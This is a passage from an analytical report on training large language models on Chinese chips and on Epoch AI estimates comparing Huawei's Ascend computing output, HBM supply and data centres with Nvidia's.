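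Limited memory shaped the training software. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* describes how Meituan divided the model among chips in six ways, recomputed some activations and automatically moved data off the accelerator when its memory was full. One of the six methods handled a table of 135 billion weights that stores information about short sequences of tokens. Tabbit reports that the superpods' fast links raised training throughput by about 30%.

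Meituan put much of its effort into finding and surviving faults. Its first deterministic operations were 20 to 70 times slower than ordinary ones, according to BestHub, but engineers rewrote one of the most important so that it lost only about 5% of its performance. The system also checked for flipped bits in memory, moved traffic away from failing links and continued with fewer machines when some broke down. 杨 reports that these measures cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%, but Meituan has not disclosed the original rate. It also reported a 1.5-fold improvement in MFU without giving the MFU itself.

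Shen notes that Meituan presented LongCat-2.0 as China's first model with more than a trillion weights to be trained entirely on domestic chips. Whether it was the first may depend on the definition, because China Telecom's TeleChat3 family, from 2025, also included a model with more than a trillion weights, which the company developed within Huawei's Ascend ecosystem.

### Xing4.1-Preview and other suppliers

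China Telecom's newest model is smaller, but its developers name the chip and explain the training software in detail. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that they pretrained the model, which has 285 billion weights, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. According to 谭's *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), the company published it as Xing4.1-Preview in November and formally launched it on 4 December.

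The developers limited the model to fewer than 300 billion weights in total and 20 billion per token. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) explains that an AI agent calls the model many times in a row, so small delays add up. The 910C chip is strong at matrix arithmetic but weaker at other operations and in memory bandwidth, so the developers also chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones. This gave the matrix units larger pieces of work and raised training throughput by about 10%.

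A common way to train a model that doesn't fit on one chip is to give each group of chips some of the layers and pass small batches of text from group to group. The first groups then finish early and the last ones start late:

idle share = (groups − 1) ÷ (batches + groups − 1)

With four groups and eight batches, the chips are idle 3/11 (27%) of the time. China Telecom avoided this idle time by spreading the weights of every layer across the chips of a supernode. The chips collect a layer's full weights just before they need them and discard the copy afterwards. Each supernode group works on different text, and only the gradients travel over the slower links between supernodes.

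In tests on 1,024 chips with texts of 262,144 tokens, this change cut the time per training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. The Muon optimizer, which calculates the weight updates, needs each weight matrix in one piece, and at first several chips repeated the same calculation. Assigning each matrix to a single chip cut the step to 28.9 seconds. Two further changes were each tested separately against that time. Saving the results of slow operations instead of recomputing them reduced the step to 26.9 seconds, and calculating some gradients earlier to free memory reduced it to 24.5 seconds.

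The developers also kept background programs off the processor cores that send work to the accelerators. This raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192. Small delays reduce throughput more in a large cluster because every chip waits for the slowest. This is one reason results from a few hundred chips are a poor guide to a full pretraining run.

*TeleChat to Xing4* gives no token count, duration or MFU for the full run, so outsiders can't calculate how much computing it took. China Telecom is now training a model with more than a trillion weights on Ascend.

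Chips from other suppliers have a shorter training record. Moore Threads has reported a training run of a 236-billion-parameter model on its own GPUs. The model's size doesn't show whether this was a full pretraining run or a demonstration, since engineers can train a large model for only a few steps. Alibaba's Qwen team was training its next model on T-Head chips in November, according to a headline listed in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026).

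### How the models score

Each of the three pretrained models came close to some of the leading models of its time on at least a few tests. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE roughly matched DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips. Pangu scored 81.3% to R1's 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and 75.3% to 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 did slightly better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 65.9% to Pangu's 64.3%. Huawei ran the Pangu tests itself, four months after R1 came out.

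Meituan compared LongCat-2.0 with American models in a later version of its model card, *LongCat-2.0*. Some of the American models' scores come from their developers' own reports, so the test conditions may differ.

| Test | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 59.5 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
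| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 79.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 81.8 | 79.5 | 75.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 88.9 | 93.6 | 92.4 |

LongCat-2.0 was competitive with GPT-5.5 in software engineering but almost ten points behind Claude Opus 4.8. American companies have since released stronger models, so the gap is now larger than the table shows.

In the most recent comparison with other Chinese models, in November, the Chinese testing organization SuperCLUE gave Xing4.1-Preview 96.2 points for agent tasks, level with Tencent's Hy3 in third place. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash shared first place with 96.6, according to 智东西's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026). Xing also came third in programming, with 73.3 points, ten more than an earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent scores are too close for the ranking to mean much. The test is also an imperfect comparison of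 hardware, because developers don't always disclose which chips they trained on.

Good benchmark scores are evidence that the hardware and software made no serious numerical errors in training. They don't show how good the chips are otherwise, because a slow chip that calculates correctly can produce the same model as a fast one. Nor do they show how long the run took, what it cost or how often it failed. Scores also depend on a model's data, design and post-training, so LongCat's weaker science score isn't a sign of a weakness in its chips. Companies have little reason to publish failed runs, and outsiders know about R2 only because people talked to a newspaper.

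### Work per chip and the size of the runs

A simple rule gives the arithmetic needed for pretraining:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Each active weight takes two operations per token in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass. LongCat-2.0 has 48 billion active weights and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about three times the computation used for Meituan's previous large model, LongCat-Flash, which had 27 billion active weights. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) reports that Meituan trained the earlier model on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days. Xing4.1-Preview would have needed only a third as much computation as LongCat-2.0 even if China Telecom had used the same number of tokens.

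The same rule can be used to compare useful work per accelerator. DeepSeek pretrained V3, the model from which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million Nvidia H800 hours, according to its technical report. The last column uses peak 16-bit throughput of 376 TFLOPS for an Ascend 910B or one die of a 910C, and 989 TFLOPS for an H800.

| Run | Tokens per second per accelerator | Useful TFLOPS | Share of peak |
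|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, Ascend | 243 | 57 | 15% |
| LongCat-2.0, unnamed chip | 231 | 67 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia H800 | 1,543 | 343 | 35% |

Each H800 used to train DeepSeek-V3 did about six times as much useful work as each chip used to train Pangu, and about five times as much as each chip used to train LongCat. Part of this lead comes from the FP8 number format, which DeepSeek used for much of the training but the Ascend 910 series doesn't support. If Meituan counted whole 910Cs rather than individual dies, LongCat's training used only 9% of the chips' peak compute.

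The 15% for Pangu is half the MFU that Huawei reported. Part of the difference arises because the rule leaves out attention and the extra layer for multi-token prediction. Huawei has also never published the 910B's peak speed. MFU figures from different developers therefore can't be safely compared unless they are calculated in the same way. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, but Llama is a dense model without expert traffic, so it is easier to train efficiently than Pangu or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

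About 9,700 H800s running at the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3 could have done LongCat's pretraining in the same 35 days. Meituan's 50,000 accelerators would draw about 20 MW at the estimated 400 W each, roughly three times as much as those H800s. These estimates fit the view in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese companies can train on weaker domestic chips if they accept higher costs.

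The penalty matters more for larger runs. LongCat-2.0 took about half as much computing as the common estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, including a large amount of post-training, and the biggest American runs have probably grown since. Meituan's cluster would need almost five years for a run the size of Grok 4's. To finish in 100 days at the same speed per accelerator, a company would need about 870,000 accelerators. If each accelerator is one die, that is 435,000 Ascend 910Cs, which have two dies each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about that many in 2026.

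## Huawei's total computing output compared with Nvidia's

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million AI chips, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power will come from chips with Chinese-made HBM.

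### The 2026 estimate

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, based mainly on peak FP8 arithmetic, and counts an Ascend 950 as 0.51 and a 910C as 0.76. The last column shows each part of Epoch AI's estimate converted at these rates.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | probably LPDDR | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
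| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 870,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's total computing output is 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's chips, mainly the B300 and Rubin, total 23 million, or roughly 25 times as much, because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and they average nearly seven times the arithmetic speed.

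Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million Ascend chips have a combined bandwidth of about 3.9 million TB/s, nearly 6% of Nvidia's total.

### From wafers to computing power

The stockpile will run out, and nobody knows how much HBM smugglers can supply. To estimate what Huawei could sustain, Epoch AI also models a case in which all its HBM comes from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC. The model starts from Wang and colleagues' forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026.

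That rate would give 360,000 wafers over a full year, but CXMT reaches it only in December, and a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. According to Epoch AI, these two delays cut the 2026 output by a factor of four. The table shows the remaining steps. It uses the yields and stacks per wafer from the earlier sections on CXMT and the 910C, so the result differs slightly from Epoch AI's.

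| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers that become chips in 2026 | a quarter of 360,000 | 90,000 |
| Working HBM stacks | 70 per wafer, 25% yield | 1.6 million |
| Memory | 24 GB per stack | 38 million GB |
| Huawei's supply | 75% of CXMT's, plus all of XMC's, which is a tenth of CXMT's | 32 million GB |
| Finished Ascend 950DTs | 96 GB each, 80% packaging yield | 270,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.51 per chip | 135,000 |

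Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei could produce 240,000 chips in 2026 using only domestic HBM, equivalent to about 121,000 H100s. Nvidia's total computing output that year would be nearly 200 times as large. The comparison leaves out Huawei's 950PR, which doesn't need HBM but probably also uses Chinese memory.

Epoch AI bases its estimate for Nvidia on the world's HBM wafers and assumes that Nvidia buys 52% of all HBM in 2026 and 44% in both 2027 and 2028.

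### Why chip performance becomes the tighter limit

Epoch AI splits the gap in computing output between Nvidia and Huawei into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Each figure is the ratio of Nvidia's value to Huawei's, assuming Huawei uses only domestic HBM.

| Nvidia's lead | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
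| Arithmetic per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total arithmetic** | **nearly 200×** | **about 100×** |
| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

In the 2026 figures, Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, at 288 GB each, carry 1.7 billion GB of HBM. Huawei's 240,000 chips, at 96 GB each, carry 23 million GB, about 1.4% as much.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make nearly 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's supply of usable HBM would grow about 12-fold in two years, but its computing output would grow only about eightfold because its newer chip has less computing power per gigabyte of memory. The Ascend 960, which Epoch AI models for 2028, has three times the memory of the 96 GB version of the 950DT but only twice the computing power. This reduces FP8 TFLOPS per gigabyte from 10.4 to 6.9.

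Nvidia, unlike Huawei, is increasing its chips' computing power relative to their memory. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra will reach 38,000 TFLOPS in FP4 with 256 GB of memory. If FP8 runs at half that speed, as on Rubin, the chip will have 74 TFLOPS per gigabyte. Much of this advantage comes from TSMC's denser transistors and larger packages, which Huawei can't match with SMIC's processes.

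However, part of the widening gap is Huawei's own choice. It could get more total computing power from the same HBM supply by putting less memory on each chip. This would require more logic dies per gigabyte of HBM, so the bottleneck could move to SMIC's wafers. Each chip would also have less room for model weights and KV caches.

The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller than the gap in arithmetic because bandwidth has improved more slowly across the industry, so chips that are a few years behind lag less in bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In 2026, the 96 GB version of the 950DT has slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's average chip. Huawei's total bandwidth from domestic HBM would then rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

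Huawei has since moved the Ascend 960DT forward to early 2027, according to the summary of the Epoch AI research in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). This narrows the gap between individual chips, since Rubin has 17.5 times the 950's FP4 speed but only 8.75 times the 960DT's. However, an earlier launch doesn't increase the supply of memory. The 23 million GB in 240,000 Ascend 950DTs would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs, which have 288 GB each according to ServerNews, and those chips would have a third less computing power in total.

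### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI considers an optimistic case for 2030 in which Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. That is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Epoch AI's calculation assumes an Ascend 980 with 384 GB of memory and 16,000 TFLOPS in FP4. Huawei's newer target is 28,000 TFLOPS in FP4 but only 7,200 in FP8, which is slightly less than half of Epoch AI's FP4 assumption. The new target raises the 2030 estimate by three-quarters if customers use FP4 and lowers it by a tenth if they use FP8.

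Huawei could not plausibly close the gap with Nvidia by smuggling HBM. If it smuggled ten times as much as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that this memory would cost more than $40 billion, at $15 per GB. At the grey-market price Stan gives, $4,000 per stack, and assuming 36 GB per stack, it would cost around $300 billion.

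Using slower memory is a more realistic way for Huawei to raise output. Epoch AI saw no sign in the original roadmap that Huawei would repeat the 950PR's use of slower memory, but the revised roadmap includes a 960PR with a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth. Making a million 960PRs a year would add about 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly doubling the domestic-HBM estimate for 2028. Huawei would still produce only about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia.

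### How much depends on guesses

The largest number in the 2026 estimate, 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. Huawei's share of the stockpile, the amount of smuggled HBM and CXMT's yield are also uncertain. This table shows the effect of changing one input at a time and then of combining the three reductions, with Nvidia's output fixed at 23 million.

| Change | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's |
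|---|---|---|
| None | 870,000 | 3.8% |
| Twice as much Chinese HBM | 990,000 | 4.3% |
| No Chinese HBM in time for 2026 | 750,000 | 3.2% |
| No smuggled HBM in 2025 or 2026 | 710,000 | 3.1% |
| Half as many 950PRs | 680,000 | 2.9% |
| All three reductions | 400,000 | 1.7% |

Huawei will quite likely have no Chinese-made HBM, given CXMT's late start. Even so, changing any single assumption leaves Huawei's total computing output close to 3–4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts the upper end of its range at 6%.

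The estimates for domestic HBM alone are more sensitive to assumptions about chip specifications. If Huawei put 144 GB in each 950DT instead of 96 GB, the same memory supply would be enough for a third fewer chips, and Nvidia's 2026 lead would grow from about 190 times to 285 times. For 2028, the main unknown is Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose reported memory ranges from 192 GB to 1 TB. With 1 TB and twice Rubin's speed, it would have about half as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Epoch AI assumes, and the gap would be about 50 times instead of 100 times. The gap is at least 20 times throughout Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

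HBM also might not be the only limit on Huawei's output. J.P. Morgan forecast that Chinese factories would make 800,000–850,000 large dies for Huawei in 2026. On the illustrative yields in the section on the Ascend 950, the same wafers could instead produce almost 3 million of the 950's smaller dies. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need 2.14 million of these dies, so the supply looks sufficient, but worse yields would leave little to spare. If packaging or logic dies run short before HBM does, Epoch AI's domestic figures become upper bounds.

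Peak arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to performance on some kinds of work. By that measure a 910C equals 0.76 H100s, but in the 2025 CloudMatrix tests it decoded DeepSeek-R1 at 89% of the speed of an H100 running SGLang. In pretraining, the measure overstates the 910C. Two of the Ascend dies that trained Pangu Ultra MoE, equivalent to one 910C, did only a third as much useful work as one of DeepSeek's H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100.

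Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* gives an engineers' rule of thumb that about four to five Ascends equal one Blackwell GPU, which is close to the ratio implied by the chips' published specifications. This is more favorable to Huawei than the 6.75-fold gap between the B300 and the Ascend 950 in FP4, but the gap is only about fivefold in FP8, the format used to calculate H100-equivalents. The rule of thumb therefore gives little reason to think Epoch AI's totals understate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's.

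### Other estimates

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 eventually converged on about 800,000, though an early one was much lower. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. Patel and colleagues called this figure "significantly off the mark" and forecast 805,000. IDC later counted 812,000 shipments in China, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000.

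For 2026 the forecasts are further apart:

| Source | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs from Chinese HBM |
| Digitimes | more than 1.06 million Huawei accelerators |
| *Wall Street Journal*, cited by Epoch AI | 1.5 million Ascends, Huawei's own expectation |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million Ascends |
| IDC, first half of 2026 only | 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China |

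To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half of the year, 60% more than in the first. That is possible if the 950PR is ramping up quickly, but Huawei can't rely on the 910C. Epoch AI's sales data, cited in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), put total 910C sales at 907,000 by the end of March, while Epoch AI's supply model counts 610,000 up to the end of 2025. If both figures are right, Huawei sold nearly 300,000 910Cs in the first quarter, about two-thirds of the year's supply, which would help explain why the chip had sold out by August.

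Huawei's behaviour also points to a shortage. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put its foreign sales plans on hold. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei openly admitted it could not meet demand. Its competitors are short of memory too. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Cambricon raised the indicated price of its 690 by 20–30% in two months, and that MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases.

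*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, roughly agrees with Epoch AI, putting Huawei's total computing output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The council uses these figures to argue for keeping the export controls, but its 2026 figure is slightly more favourable to Huawei than Epoch AI's.

Claims about the Chinese market can give a very different impression of how the two companies compare. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although IDC ranked Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that foreign chips will almost disappear from that market. The claim and the forecast could both prove right without any change in Huawei's output, because Huawei's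 market share also rises when Nvidia sells less.

### What the 2025 forecast missed

The low forecast for 2026 by Patel and colleagues assumed that no more foreign memory would arrive. Its midpoint was equivalent to about 210,000 H100s. Huawei shipped nearly twice that many chips in the first six months of the year.

Epoch AI expects even less computing power from Chinese HBM than the forecast did, about 121,000 H100-equivalents. Its total is higher because stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM adds about 367,000 and the 950PR adds 379,000.

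Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory partly because it is poorly suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task. That objection still applies to Huawei's prefill chip, the 950PR, because the model has to generate all those attempts, which is decode work. The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's units in 2026 and 44% of their arithmetic capacity, but only 31% of their memory bandwidth. Slower memory therefore raised Huawei's output most for prefill, which needs less bandwidth than decode.

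### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite images provide separate evidence of how much computing power Huawei has installed. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye identified four buildings there with the dense cooling that AI servers need. They estimated from the size and number of cooling units that the buildings could support 286 MW of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that three of the buildings were running.

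Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips from Huawei's sales in the months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That was about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November. This lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. The site has more computing power than all the Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

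Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after Huawei fills another building with Ascend 950s. Two other Chinese sites, in Ulanqab and Wuhu, may already be slightly larger than Horinger, but using either one instead would change the comparison little. How widely each country spreads its chips matters more, because a country with many medium-sized sites can have a large total. Horinger holds only about 11% of the 910Cs sold by March 2026.

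China has ample data-centre capacity for more chips, which are scarcer there than power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts that capacity at more than 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States. Horinger uses 170 MW for its 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, Huawei's whole 2026 output would need about 1.8 GW. However, some older buildings could not cool such dense equipment, as Horinger's north zone shows.

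### Nvidia chips inside and outside China

Chinese companies can add to this supply with Nvidia hardware. An H200 has the H100's arithmetic speed, so the 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong in early November equaled about two-thirds of Huawei's computing output for the year. The 200,000 or so that Chinese officials were willing to allow in for training would equal nearly a quarter. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip, so imports on that scale now look unlikely.

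Smugglers also bring complete accelerators into China. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected "meaningful volumes" of H100s and small numbers of B200s to reach China through other countries.

Renting US computing power through the cloud may matter more than either. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models in an American cloud and could use Blackwell GPUs from Oracle and Google. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* noted in May 2026 that the rules set no limit on how much a Chinese customer could rent, and that nobody outside the cloud companies knew the total. A tenth of a site like Colossus 2 would provide almost twice the computing power of Horinger. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't enforce its policies without a measure such as requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

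Rented chips are better suited to training models than to serving them to users, because China restricts the export of its users' data. Washington can also cut off access to rented chips more easily than to chips already in China. The November 2026 BIS rule cuts off some of this access, but its effect on Chinese companies will not be clear before February 2027, when the grace period for existing suppliers ends.
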